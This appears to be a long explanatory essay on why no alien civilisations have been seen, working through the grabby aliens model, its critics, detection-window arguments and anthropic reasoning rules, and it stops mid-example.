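Being in the first hundredth is harder to attribute to luck than being in the first tenth, which is only mildly surprising. Hanson and colleagues find that we are in the first hundredth unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

A deadline would make our early appearance much less surprising. If grabby civilisations soon take all the space, new civilisations can't arise later on planets that could have lasted for trillions of years, and our date is fairly ordinary among civilisations born before the deadline. Hanson and colleagues prefer this to the usual explanation, that planets around small stars are unfit for life. Those planets may keep one face permanently towards their star, be damaged by its flares or lose their atmospheres,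 but these are obstacles to life that develops as it did on Earth. Many planets seem to be covered in ocean, where most of these problems would matter much less.

Something other than settlers could also set the deadline. Some physicists think empty space could decay into a different state, and the decay would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Hanson and colleagues would count a civilisation that set this off as grabby. Humanity's early appearance is therefore evidence for some deadline, and only indirectly evidence for civilisations that spread and prosper.

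### Three parameters from three facts

In the model, the chance that a grabby civilisation has arisen in a given region by time t is (t/k)^n, unless another has already taken the region. The constant k sets how soon they appear, the power n sets how sharply the rate rises, and the speed s sets how fast they spread. One fact fixes each parameter:

- **The power n** comes from the dates of major steps in Earth's history. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.
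- **The constant k** comes from our own date, on the assumption that we are equally likely to hold any rank, from first to last, among the dates at which grabby civilisations arise.
- **The speed s** comes from the absence of any large, altered region in our sky. Slow expanders would be easy to see before they arrived, so the speed must be more than about half that of light.

The model uses our date to estimate k, although we are not grabby and may never be. Hanson and colleagues compare this to estimating a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without jumping. The comparison holds if civilisations at our stage arise on the same schedule as grabby ones, so the model assumes that a civilisation that becomes grabby does so within about ten million years of reaching our stage. It also treats the transition as a single try that succeeds or fails, or at most as a short delay.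 If the transition were itself a hard step, n would be higher and our date would come before the typical grabby date.

Three facts are just enough to fix the model's three parameters, so no facts are left to test it. A good fit is therefore not evidence that grabby civilisations exist. Evidence for them has to come from the earliness argument.

### How the simulation runs

The simulation uses coordinates that remove the expansion of the universe, so galaxies stay in place and fronts move at a constant speed. In these coordinates, a power of n in ordinary time becomes roughly 3n. Each run then has three stages:

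1. The program scatters 100 million possible origins at random through a box and gives each a random date, with later dates more likely according to the power law.
2. Starting with the earliest, it deletes every origin that the front of an earlier surviving civilisation would already have reached.
3. It rescales the times so that today matches the date of one of the survivors, and repeats this for every rank we might hold.

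Changing s or k only stretches or shrinks the resulting pattern, so Hanson and colleagues only need to run the model for different values of n. They report results for two combinations in detail. Each range in the table covers the middle half of the outcomes.

| | Half light speed, n = 6 | Three-quarters of light speed, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of origin, billions of years after the Big Bang | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
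| Share of the universe already taken at that date | 17% to 68% | 19% to 71% |
| Wait from origin until contact with another grabby civilisation | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |

The model's main estimates are that grabby civilisations now hold 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants, if they became grabby, could meet another grabby civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years. The earliest civilisations tend to end up with the most territory. In the first combination, we are fairly early even with a deadline, since more than three-quarters of grabby civilisations arise after today.

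The figure of 40–50% sounds like a discovery about the universe, but it follows almost entirely from assuming that our date is typical. Kipping's exponential formula shows why. Let X be the expected number of fronts that have reached a given place, so that e^(−X) is the chance that the place is still free. The number of possible origins grows as the power 3n of the model's time. X grows as the power 3n + 3, because each front also spreads through three dimensions. The number of possible origins is therefore proportional to X^(n/(n+1)). A civilisation can arise only where the place is still free, and averaging over all those that do gives

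average share already taken = 1 − 2^(−n/(n+1))

This is 40% for n = 3, 45% for n = 6 and 47% for n = 12. It does not depend on the speed or the constant k. Any model in which expanders arise in this way and we hold a typical rank among them gives nearly the same answer, regardless of what astronomers have seen.

### The ratio of quiet to grabby civilisations

The model described so far does not depend on how many civilisations reach our stage but never become grabby. Hanson and colleagues account for these quiet civilisations with a fourth number, R, which is their ratio to grabby ones. A civilisation at our stage therefore has a 1/R chance of becoming grabby.

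A rough calculation links R to the number of quiet civilisations in our Galaxy. Suppose one grabby civilisation arises for every 10 million average galaxies, which is within the model's range. Most galaxies are much smaller than ours, and Hanson and colleagues count the Milky Way as 1,000 average ones, so there is one grabby civilisation for every 10,000 galaxies like ours. If the transition chance is one in 10,000, each such galaxy will have had about one quiet civilisation, but if it is one in 100, only one such galaxy in 100 will have had any.

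The simulation gives three thresholds for n = 6 and expansion at nearly the speed of light:

- To expect even one other quiet civilisation whose light could be reaching us now, from anywhere in the universe, the transition chance must be below about one in 1,000.
- To expect one that ever existed in our Galaxy, it must be below about one in 10,000.
- To expect one that is active in our Galaxy now, it must be below about one in 10 million.

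The thresholds for civilisations whose light is reaching us and for those active now assume that a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. The threshold for those active now is much stricter because, with n = 6, only about one in 2,300 of the civilisations that have ever arisen did so in the last million years. A lifetime ten times shorter lowers the required chance tenfold. With Garrett's lifetime of 100 to 200 years, the chance would have to be below about one in 70 billion. Slower expansion relaxes all three thresholds, by a factor of four to eight at half the speed of light.

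| Transition chance | Quiet civilisations that ever arose in our Galaxy | Quiet civilisations active there now, if each lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 per 4,000 such galaxies | 1 per 4 million such galaxies |
| 1 in 100 | 1 per 100 such galaxies | 1 per 100,000 such galaxies |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 per 1,000 such galaxies |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 1 |

The 40% in the top row is the median estimate of humanity's chance of becoming grabby in a Twitter poll by one of the model's creators. Anyone who agrees with it should expect to find nobody else in the Galaxy, past or present. Someone who expects radio searches to succeed soon has to believe that hardly any civilisation becomes grabby. Hanson and colleagues call such low chances depressing because they think that in many of the futures where we don't become grabby, extinction or some permanent limit prevents us. A civilisation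 could also choose to stay small, which has the same effect in the model.

The two thresholds for our Galaxy are probably too high. Hanson and colleagues assume 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a cube about 3.3 billion light years on a side), with an average of 100 million stars each, or 7 × 10^15 stars in total. Kipping estimates about 10^18 stars for the same volume, based on measurements of the total mass in stars. That is about 140 times as many, so the same number of grabby civilisations means about 140 times fewer per star. The transition chance needed to expect one other civilisation in the Galaxy's history then falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 1.4 million. The threshold for light reaching us from anywhere doesn't change, because it doesn't involve counting galaxies.

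### The model does not measure the transition chance

In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* (2024), Hanson says that he and his colleagues calculate what follows from many values of the chance of becoming grabby, and don't estimate the chance itself. He is replying to the astronomer Avi Loeb, who in 2024 took the argument to be that R must be over 10,000 and our own chance therefore less than one in 10,000. Hanson says this is backwards, because R has to be that large only if other civilisations have lived in our Galaxy. If none ever has, 10,000 is an upper limit on R, and our chances might be high.

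Fitting the grabby aliens model to these data gives only the rate at which civilisations reach our stage multiplied by the chance that one then makes the transition. The absence of visible aliens limits this same product. Assuming that we appeared at a typical date turns the limit into an estimate, but it doesn't separate the two factors, so the transition chance can't be estimated by itself from these data.

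In a 2024 video, Kipping divided the product very differently, suggesting that intelligence may be inevitable on a planet like ours, given a few billion years, and that the chance of then becoming grabby may be "just incredibly small". Hanson finds it hard to believe that the chance is so small, because rough engineering calculations suggest that interstellar colonisation is possible, even at high speed, and he thinks competition would push civilisations to attempt it. He would rather believe that a step early in the history of life almost always goes wrong. Both think grabby civilisations are scarce, but they disagree about whether the improbable part comes before or after our stage, and none of the simulation's results bear on that question.

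### Small stars and the case for a deadline

Kipping has a simpler explanation for why we exist so early. If red dwarfs can't host observers, the calculation should exclude the planets with trillions of years ahead of them. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) argues that red dwarfs can't host observers from two facts, that we orbit a yellow star and that we live very early in an era of starlight that should last about 10 trillion years.

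This explanation works well on Hanson and colleagues' own figures. If advanced life requires six hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, up to 10.6% of advanced life appears by today. Our arriving this early would then have a roughly one-in-ten chance, which hardly needs a cosmic deadline to explain it. Hanson and colleagues are right that the explanation requires small stars to be almost entirely unsuitable for life, not just less suitable than heavier ones. But nobody has shown that small stars are suitable, and the case for grabby civilisations depends on their being so.

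A deadline would also partly explain why we don't orbit a red dwarf. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that planets around red dwarfs must be at least 10,000 times less suitable than Earth, but they assumed that life on those planets has trillions of years to evolve. With a deadline, the main advantage of these planets is that there are more of them. Kipping's *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021) proposes a possible test. If surveys find that temperate, Earth-sized planets are much scarcer around the smallest red dwarfs than around heavier stars, that would help to explain why we orbit the Sun, even without a deadline.

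Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) is the most thorough independent check. Cook reproduced the calculation that makes us look early, but not the conclusion that grabby civilisations lie in our future. He compared a wide range of possible universes by how well each predicts a civilisation like ours, which appeared 4.5 billion years into its planet's 5.5 billion habitable years and sees no grabby civilisations. Reasoning as if we were a random draw from all the civilisations that exist, he became about 85% confident that there are no grabby civilisations in the part of the universe we could ever affect. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, it is almost certain that there are many. The 85% figure depends on how long planets can stay habitable. If it is certain that planets around long-lived stars support advanced life, grabby civilisations in our future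 become more likely than not.

Cook also objects that Hanson and colleagues change the group they compare us with. They treat us as typical of life on planets that last about as long as Earth when they estimate the number of hard steps, but compare us with life on all planets, including those that last for trillions of years, when they argue that we are early. We aren't especially early compared with life on planets that last about as long as Earth, because those planets will stop producing life within about 50 billion years, once star formation has ended. If the comparison is with life on all planets, finding ourselves on a short-lived one is strong evidence that there are few hard steps or that long-lived planets aren't habitable.

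In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson replies that he and his colleagues had already made this point. Our earliness could be explained by few hard steps, short-lived planets or a deadline, and anyone who rules out the deadline must accept one of the others. He attributes Cook's result to Cook's starting assumptions, which favoured few hard steps and a maximum habitable lifetime of around 10 billion years. When Cook assumed a typical maximum of 500 billion years instead, the probability of less than one grabby civilisation per observable universe fell to about 60%. That outcome is still more likely than not, so the starting assumptions explain only part of the disagreement.

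Cook then pointed out that even with a deadline, planets that stay habitable for longer are more likely to produce civilisations. If the universe became habitable after 5 billion years and the deadline comes at 20 billion, a planet that stays habitable throughout has about three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, it is 3^6, or 729, times as likely to produce a civilisation. In one of his examples, about 5,200 grabby civilisations arise by then, enough to set a deadline. Yet those parameters predict our situation 10,000 times less well than a neighbouring choice with almost no grabby civilisations.

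The original calculation also implies that if planets can stay habitable for more than about 20 billion years and there are more than four hard steps, fewer than 10% of the stars that have produced advanced life by today should have formed as late as the Sun. Hanson and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer fewer steps, or to suppose that life completed some of them near an older star before travelling here. A deadline in the future doesn't remove this problem, because it gives young stars no extra time before today.

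We can learn little about the transition chance from Cook's numbers either. He assumed from the start that it was at least 1%. In the possible universe that best predicted our situation, 2.5% of civilisations became grabby, and in another he describes in detail, 90% did.

### Speed and appearance

The model gives every grabby civilisation the same speed. Hanson and colleagues argue that expansion fronts advance by stopping, developing local resources and moving on, and that competition over such distances should push all civilisations towards the same maximum speed. Fast civilisations would take most of the space even if speeds varied, which limits the effect of this simplification. If nine in ten expanded at 30% of light speed and one in ten at 90%, the fast ones would account for three-quarters of the fronts that reach a given place. Slow civilisations would be much easier to see, though,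 so an empty sky requires nearly all civilisations to be fast.

Kipping calls the high speed a "Get Out of Jail Free card" and says that no experiment could falsify it. Loeb adds that travel near the speed of light would take unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson answers that he infers the speed from the empty sky rather than assuming it, and that engineers will learn how fast ships can go long before anyone meets an alien. But his inference holds only if grabby civilisations exist, since an empty sky needs no explanation if they don't. Kipping had been more favourable in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), written with Lewis, which treats the idea as testable in principle by searching distant galaxies. Kipping and Lewis also see a tension between the model and the principle that our surroundings are typical of the universe, since most places would be full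 and ours is empty. Under the model, however, only empty places contain observers like us, so we should expect ours to be empty.

The assumption that grabby territory looks different is easier to give up. Ivliev thinks expanders may leave stars shining much as before, a possibility Hanson and colleagues also consider. In that case, the model limits how densely grabby civilisations are spaced but not how visible they are. As long as we would notice being inside such a territory, our date still fixes the constant k, and the results for dates and shares of the universe still hold. But the empty sky no longer sets a minimum expansion speed. At a tenth of light speed, each civilisation would end up with a thousandth as many galaxies as at nearly light speed, and other grabby civilisations would be about ten times closer.

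### If the power law fails

The simulation requires a power law for whole galaxies, not just for single planets. Hanson and colleagues compared this power law with their more detailed calculation and found that it is usually within a factor of two if there are at least three hard steps and planets can last more than 50 billion years. It is less accurate if we are among the earliest grabby civilisations, the case in which the model also gives the longest waits and the largest territories.

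Mills and colleagues raise the more serious doubt that there may have been no hard steps. We would still look early if civilisations were equally likely to appear at any time in a planet's life, because planets around small stars can last for trillions of years. But if a civilisation usually appears once a planet's air and oceans are ready, after a few billion years, the time remaining hardly matters. When civilisations appear would then depend on when planets form, and our date wouldn't be remarkable. That would remove the basis for the model's estimate of n and the main reason it gives for believing in grabby civilisations.

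The universe would be easier to fill, however. Let N be the number of possible origins per unit of volume up to now, and τ the model's time since the Big Bang. In a universe that contains only matter, the expected number of fronts to reach a given place is

X = (4π/3) × N × (sτ)³ × 6/((3n + 1)(3n + 2)(3n + 3))

The last fraction is 1/20 if civilisations arise at a constant rate (n = 1) and 1/1,330 if n = 6. With six hard steps, most expanders start late and have had little time to spread, so half-filling the universe by today takes about 66 times as many as it does at a constant rate. Kipping assumes a constant rate, takes our date as given, and shows without hard steps that a few expanders are enough.

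Fewer expanders also mean a lower threshold for the transition chance. With the corrected number of stars, the chance had to be below about one in 1.4 million for our Galaxy to have had one other civilisation in its history. A constant rate lowers this threshold to roughly one in 100 million, within about a factor of ten of the one in a billion from Kipping's own model. This assumes that the universe is about half full, and without the earliness argument there is no reason to think so. If it is emptier, the chance must be lower still. For expansion at nearly the speed of light, the thresholds therefore still hold as upper limits without the hard steps, but the predictions of who is out there and when we would meet them no longer hold.

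## The view that transitions leave little to see

The limits on the transition chance all assume that a successful transition leads to something we would notice, on Earth or in the sky. If it usually doesn't, civilisations could be common and most could come through safely, and we would still see nothing. They may pass quickly through the stage at which our instruments can detect them, never grow outwards, or spread between the stars without building anything conspicuous.

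### A window of about twenty doublings

Unlike his AI filter, Garrett's later explanation of the silence doesn't require a catastrophe. *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) argues that a civilisation may last for aeons but use technology we know how to detect for only a short time. The Drake equation should then use the length of this detection window instead of the civilisation's lifetime. Sagan suggested in 1973 that a civilisation 1,000 years ahead of us might be undetectable. Garrett replaces that fixed figure with one that depends on how fast technology advances.

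The main example in *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) is our own radio output. Between about 1930 and 1990, a small number of powerful transmitters dominated it, each broadcasting on a narrow band of frequencies. Since then, huge numbers of weak digital devices have taken over, and they spread their signals across broad bands. Most searches for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) still target narrow-band signals, which we have largely stopped producing ourselves.

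Garrett describes a civilisation's technology with a single number, K, and derives the window in four steps:

1. K grows exponentially, so at time t it is K₀e^(αt), where K₀ is the starting level and α is the growth rate per year.
2. We can detect the civilisation only while K lies between a lower level, Kmin, and an upper level, Kmax. Below Kmin, its signals are too weak to observe at interstellar distances. Above Kmax, it relies on physics or media that our instruments can't pick up.
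3. Solving the equation for t gives the dates at which K reaches the two levels: ln(Kmin/K₀)/α and ln(Kmax/K₀)/α.
4. The difference between these dates is the length of the window: τ = ln(Kmax/Kmin)/α.

Since α is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, the window equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two levels. Garrett assumes that a technology improves a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, which takes about 20 doublings.

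| Growth | Doubling time | α per year | Detection window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (pre-industrial) | 100 years | 0.007 | about 2,000 years |
| Moderate (late 20th century) | 25 years | 0.03 | about 500 years |
| Rapid (early AI era) | 5 years | 0.14 | about 100 years |
| Driven by superintelligent machines | about 8 months or less | 1 or more | under 20 years |

The millionfold range is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it much. A range of 10^15 would take 50 doublings instead of 20, which would make every window two and a half times as long.

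Suppose one civilisation enters its detectable window every 1,000 years somewhere in the Galaxy. If the window lasts 100 years, the average number detectable at any moment is 100/1,000, or 0.1. If it lasts 20 years, the average is 0.02. Signal travel time does not change these averages as long as civilisations have been appearing at a steady rate. Even if astronomers had listened perfectly to the whole Galaxy for the past 60 years, they would have had only about a 15% chance of detecting a civilisation with a 100-year window. Yet at that rate, the Galaxy would have produced 9.3 million civilisations over the 9.3 billion years in Kipping's early-start model, and most of them could still exist.

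Finding no civilisations can be evidence that transitions are fast. Suppose a new civilisation appears every 1,000 years on average. If each is detectable for 2,000 years, an average of two would be detectable at any time, and a complete survey would have only a 14% chance of finding none. If each is detectable for 100 years, that chance would be 90%. An empty survey would therefore favour fast transitions over slow ones by nearly seven to one. But if a new civilisation appears only once in a million years, a complete survey would almost certainly find nothing in either case, so we would learn almost nothing about the pace of transitions.

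The formula is doubtful because nobody knows how to measure K. Garrett takes his two slower doubling times from Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge was growing, and there is no obvious reason for radio transmitters to become obsolete at that rate. Powerful broadcasting on Earth lasted about 60 years, but the model gives a window of 500 years for the growth rate of the late twentieth century. Earth's history therefore supports the idea of short windows better than it supports the formula.

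### What stays detectable

The most important assumption is that there is an upper limit on the technology we can detect. Garrett imagines advanced civilisations communicating by neutrinos or gravitational waves, in messages we could not detect. But he notes that conservation of energy applies to every technology. A machine that uses a great deal of energy must give off a great deal of heat, which astronomers can detect without understanding the machine. He expects structures that collect a star's energy to last for millions of years. He also allows that a civilisation might leave automatic beacons running for millennia, though he thinks we might have expected to detect those already. An advanced AI might build stronger radio beacons instead of abandoning radio.

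A civilisation's growth can also level off before it leaves the detectable window, and it then stays detectable for as long as it keeps the same technology. As with lifetimes, a few very long windows would account for more detectable civilisations than all the short ones. If one new civilisation appeared every 1,000 years and one in 1,000 of them remained detectable for 10 million years, about ten of these would be detectable at any moment, compared with 0.1 from ordinary 100-year windows.

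A short window therefore protects only a transition model's claim about visibility, and only for signals that a civilisation gives up as it advances. It does not answer Hart's argument, because a civilisation that has abandoned radio can still send out settlers or machines, and one expanding civilisation among the 9.3 million could fill the Galaxy.

Because of these exceptions, Garrett recommends looking for broadband radio leakage, waste heat and unexplained dimming of stars. His simulations with colleagues suggest that the combined signals from Earth's mobile networks and radar would be detectable, but only to a civilisation with better receivers than ours.

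### Brief and unusually bright

Garrett expects searches to be more likely to find civilisations that advance slowly, because they stay detectable for longer. If half of all civilisations advanced slowly and were detectable for 2,000 years, and the other half were detectable for 20 years, 99% of those detectable at any moment would be the slow ones. But this calculation assumes that all civilisations are equally easy to detect during those periods.

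Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, expects the first civilisation we detect to be unusually loud, because bright sources are easier to detect, and probably in a short and possibly final phase. Astronomers have often found the extreme cases first. The first confirmed planets outside the solar system orbit a pulsar, the remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets known by December 2025 do. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, although giants make up less than 1% of all stars. Kipping thinks the brightest display a civilisation like ours could produce would be a global nuclear war.

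His model starts with a fraction f of civilisations that have a loud phase. The phase takes up a fraction t of their lives, and during it they are B times as bright as usual. Because light spreads out with the square of distance, we can see a source that is B times as bright from √B times as far away, and so within a volume B^(3/2) times as large. The ratio of loud to quiet civilisations among those we can detect is therefore approximately

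loud ÷ quiet = f × t × B^(3/2)

If f × t is one in a million, loud civilisations dominate once they are more than 10,000 times as bright as quiet ones.

Kipping then assumes that each civilisation has a fixed amount of energy to use over its lifetime. If it releases a share q of that energy during its loud phase, its brightness rises by a factor of q/t, and the ratio becomes f × q^(3/2)/√t. Suppose every civilisation is loud for a millionth of its life, such as four days out of 10,000 years. Loud civilisations would dominate if they released more than 1% of their lifetime energy in that phase.

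That threshold rises quickly if only some civilisations ever become loud. It is about 5% if one in ten does and 22% if one in a hundred does. If only one in a thousand does, that one would have to use its entire lifetime's energy in four days.

The power of 3/2 also assumes that civilisations are spread evenly in three dimensions. This is reasonable for our neighbourhood and for distances covering many galaxies, but the Galaxy's disc is only about 1,000 light years thick. Over distances much greater than that, the number of sources in range grows with the area of the disc within range, so it is proportional to B. The ratio then becomes f × q, which can never exceed one. In the four-day example it is 1%.

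However, these ratios compare what we could detect at a single moment. A ten-year survey will catch about 1,000 times as many four-day episodes as a snapshot, but hardly any more of the long-lived quiet civilisations. It would detect ten loud civilisations for every quiet one, even in a flat disc. This is a good argument for the surveys Kipping recommends, which repeatedly image large areas of sky and flag any change in brightness, spectrum or motion that known astrophysics can't easily explain. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is one of the facilities he names.

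Kipping's hypothesis predicts which kind of civilisation we would see first, but it doesn't explain why we have seen none. It weakens the claim a transition model can make about visibility, since a transition might be visible only while it is happening or going wrong. If the first civilisation we find is destroying itself, that would be poor evidence that most civilisations destroy themselves, just as the pulsar planets were a poor guide to planets in general.

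### Machines that stay at home

A civilisation could also remain small after its transition. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that biological intelligence may be a brief stage almost everywhere. Chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of living brains but not of computers, and on Earth machines may overtake humans within one or two centuries and could then last for billions of years. Rees and Livio think machines will not evolve by natural selection, so they need not be aggressive or expansionist and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives".

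Natural selection can act on machines as well as living cells, because it requires only copies that differ slightly and pass on their differences, some of which lead to more copies. If machines copy themselves, the lineages that spread will outnumber those that stay put. Machines on a single planet might prevent this by checking every copy against the original. Between stars, a correction takes years to arrive, and machines that build with local materials have to adapt to what they find. A single machine that never copied itself would avoid selection, but it would have to survive billions of years of accidents without a replacement.

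Such long lives also give a civilisation more time to change its mind and expand. If its chance of starting to expand is one in a billion per year, it has a 99% chance of starting within 5 billion years. The 9.3 million civilisations in the earlier example would now be 4.7 billion years old on average. We would expect fewer than one of them to have started expanding only if the yearly chance for each were below about one in 4 × 10^16. Rees and Livio also say that we will not be able to fathom the motives of such machines, which makes it hard to be confident that they all stay at home.

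Popov argues that a rational AI would give up on conquering the Galaxy. This explanation has an advantage here because it proposes a reason to stay at home that civilisations would share. Ivliev pointed out, though, that it leaves other motives for expansion, such as keeping backups.

If these arguments succeed, transitions could be likely and fast without anyone ever reaching Earth. But a civilisation could still be visible at home, which matters more if civilisations last a long time. If one in 100,000 of the 9.3 million civilisations had surrounded its star with collectors that still worked (a Dyson sphere), the Galaxy would contain about 90 such stars. Rees and Livio advise astronomers to look for Dyson spheres and for artefacts in the solar system. They expect any signal we detect to be a by-product or malfunction of some complex machine, because we might not recognise a message. Engineers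 on Earth already compress signals until they look almost like noise.

### Turning inward, or waiting

In his transcension hypothesis, published in 2012, John Smart proposes that civilisations shrink because they develop towards ever denser and more efficient computation. The title of his paper claims that sufficiently advanced civilisations "invariably leave our universe".

Ivliev's case for backups applies here too, since one local disaster could destroy a highly concentrated civilisation. Inward growth rules out expansion only if computing at home is a better use of the next unit of energy than a distant backup, however much energy already goes to computing. A civilisation that used 99.99% of its energy for dense computers and the rest for self-copying probes would still expand. Transcension therefore protects the expansion claim only if civilisations turn inward completely. It also predicts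 small, intense sources of waste heat, unless civilisations can leave the universe.

The aestivation hypothesis, which Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017, gives civilisations a reason to stay dormant until the universe is colder. Aestivation is dormancy in summer. A computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Space is now at about 2.7 kelvin. In the very distant future, it should approach about 10^-30 kelvin, and the same energy would then allow some 10^30 times as many erasures. A civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible should therefore save its energy and stay dormant through the present era.

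Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel published a reply to the aestivation argument in 2019. Erasing a bit means moving a bit of disorder somewhere else, and the argument assumes that it can only go into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of matter that is far from its maximum disorder. A computer can transfer its disorder to that matter, using up one bit of the remaining order for each bit erased. That ratio stays the same as the universe cools, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting. It also loses resources in the meantime, because stars burn their fuel and distant galaxies move out of reach.

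Even without these objections, aestivation would support the visibility claim rather than the expansion claim, because a civilisation could take over many galaxies before going dormant. A civilisation saving energy for later would also have good reason to stop stars from radiating theirs away. The ordinary starlight we see in every direction is therefore evidence that nobody is saving energy on a large scale.

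### Expansion without visible engineering

Ivliev expects advanced civilisations to expand quietly. He sets the threshold at the point where AI can run mines, factories and computers beyond the home planet with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity might reach it in 50 to 200 years. After that, a civilisation would have the resources to send probes to other stars even if it had no interest in settling there.

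At 1% of light speed, Ivliev's 10-kilogram probes would take 10,000 years to travel 100 light years. At 10%, they would take 1,000 years but need a hundred times as much energy. A square kilometre of solar collectors in space could still gather that much energy in about 40 days, assuming no losses. He supposes that each successful probe builds two or three more from local materials, which would produce between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. The civilisation would limit the copying and keep the ability to shut down any outpost.

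These outposts could store archives and genomes, observe living planets or provide spare computing. None of that requires enclosing a star. An outpost could run on very little power, lie dormant for long periods and keep away from planets with life.

Quiet expansion would leave little to see, however likely transitions are and however far civilisations expand, but Ivliev doesn't think it explains why we have found no probes here. If an old civilisation had passed his threshold within reach of us, he would expect probes or traces of mining in the solar system or around nearby stars. He concludes from their absence that there was probably no such civilisation. He accepts that probes could be here undetected, but objects that all of them would have to stay hidden and avoid using resources on a large scale.

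This objection is too strong for the probes he describes. A dead 10-kilogram machine on an asteroid could go unnoticed even if nobody had hidden it, and nobody has searched thoroughly for one. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts that Freitas looked at several gravitationally stable points in the early 1980s. The lack of known artefacts is therefore good evidence against large-scale mining but very weak evidence against a few small probes.

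His proposal makes predictions that astronomers can test. They should find few or no galaxies whose civilisations use most of the starlight. They might find small, inactive objects on the Moon, on asteroids or in stable orbits, and brief, directed signals that don't repeat. Around nearby stars, they might also find artificial light on a planet's night side or dust in patterns that natural processes wouldn't produce. If careful searches of all these places found nothing, Ivliev's conclusion that no old expander has reached us would be much stronger.

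### When being noticed is dangerous

Ivliev's outposts are quiet because they have no need to be conspicuous. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, instead proposes that conspicuous civilisations tend not to survive. If life is common and species from different planets sometimes meet, conspicuous species may attract attackers, so most survivors will be species that nobody noticed. These species need not have hidden deliberately, since some might have no interest in advertising themselves and others might live in places that look worthless to everyone else.

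Kent recognises that this argument could be self-defeating. When a conspicuous species suddenly disappears, observers elsewhere can infer that an attacker is nearby. A potential attacker may therefore hold back for fear of being attacked in turn, so the conspicuous species survives. For this reason, Kent claims only that selection greatly reduces the number of conspicuous species. He adds that a quiet species might destroy a noisy neighbour before the neighbour draws hunters to the area.

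The hunters would also have to arrive quickly. Suppose one civilisation becomes conspicuous every 1,000 years, and the nearest hunters are 1,000 light years away and travel at a tenth of light speed. Its light takes 1,000 years to reach them, and they take another 10,000 years to get there, so it is visible for 11,000 years. On average, 11 civilisations would be visible across the Galaxy at any moment. To bring the average below one, hunters would have to be within about 90 light years of every new civilisation. Covering the Galaxy's disc that closely would take more than two million outposts. At this rate, Kent's mechanism can explain the silence only if the hunters have already expanded through the Galaxy without being seen.

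This view protects the visibility claim and explains why civilisations might not expand. It still predicts that a few conspicuous civilisations will abruptly go silent. Several such disappearances close together in space and time would be hard to explain as separate accidents.

A model that originated in an online forum gives quiet outposts of this kind a different role. Its quiet expansionist aliens spread as far as grabby civilisations do, but leave stars and planets looking natural and allow new life to evolve. They intervene only to stop younger civilisations from becoming powerful enough to rival them. They might keep settlements sparse to avoid internal conflict, stay hidden from possible enemies, or want to study new civilisations as they develop.

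The objection that not every civilisation would make the same choice is weaker against this model than against most. The first expander in a region could impose its rule on all later ones, so only one civilisation has to choose to be quiet. But it would have to keep its own outposts obedient for billions of years, even though its orders could take thousands of years to reach them. A rebellious outpost could become visible by using whole stars for energy. The loyal majority might crush it, but they would have to act before it grew too strong.

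A quiet civilisation that leaves most energy unused might also expand more slowly and let louder rivals take territory first. That depends on how much energy the frontier needs, since lightweight probes could probably travel just as fast whether or not the stars behind them were enclosed. The grabby aliens model explains why we appeared so early in the universe's history, but this model does so only if the quiet civilisation eventually stops new life from evolving. If small stars can't support observers, our date may need no such explanation.

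In this model, only the visibility claim has to be false for the first civilisation in a region. That civilisation could have had an excellent chance of a fast transition and taken over a large part of the universe. Civilisations that arose later in its territory would have almost no chance of becoming expanders, so they would face a late filter, enforced by the first civilisation. We could be one of these later civilisations, because life like ours can evolve inside the territory.

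The model allows for monitoring devices near Earth and predicts that something would stop us if we became powerful enough to be rivals. It predicts nothing unusual in distant galaxies, provided that other expanders are quiet too. An empty universe would look the same through a telescope, so the absence of visible aliens is not evidence for the model over an empty universe, or the reverse.

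## Whether our not having been reached is evidence

All five views start from the observation that expanders haven't reached Earth. But if expanders prevent observers like us from arising wherever they settle, we were bound to find ourselves somewhere unreached, however common expanders are. Our not having been reached may still be evidence against a nearly full universe, but that depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which philosophers haven't agreed on.

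### Two rules for counting observers

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers of your kind who actually exist. This group, called the reference class, might include every conscious being or only people at our stage of technology. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you give a hypothesis more weight in proportion to the number of observers like you who would exist if it were true.

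Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, distinguishes the self-sampling assumption (SSA) from the self-indication assumption (SIA) by what could have happened instead. Under SSA, you could have been another member of the reference class, whereas under SIA you might never have existed, so your existence is evidence for hypotheses that make it more likely.

An example with two possible worlds shows how much this matters.

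| | World E (early filter) | World L (late filter) |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that reach our stage, per million | 1 | 1,000 |
| Transition chance | 100% | 0.1% |
| Expanders per million planets | 1 | 1 |

The real numbers would have to be billions of times smaller for Kipping's model to leave most of the universe untouched, but only the ratios matter here. Someone who starts with even odds between the two worlds would estimate our own transition chance at about 50%, the average of 100% and 0.1%.

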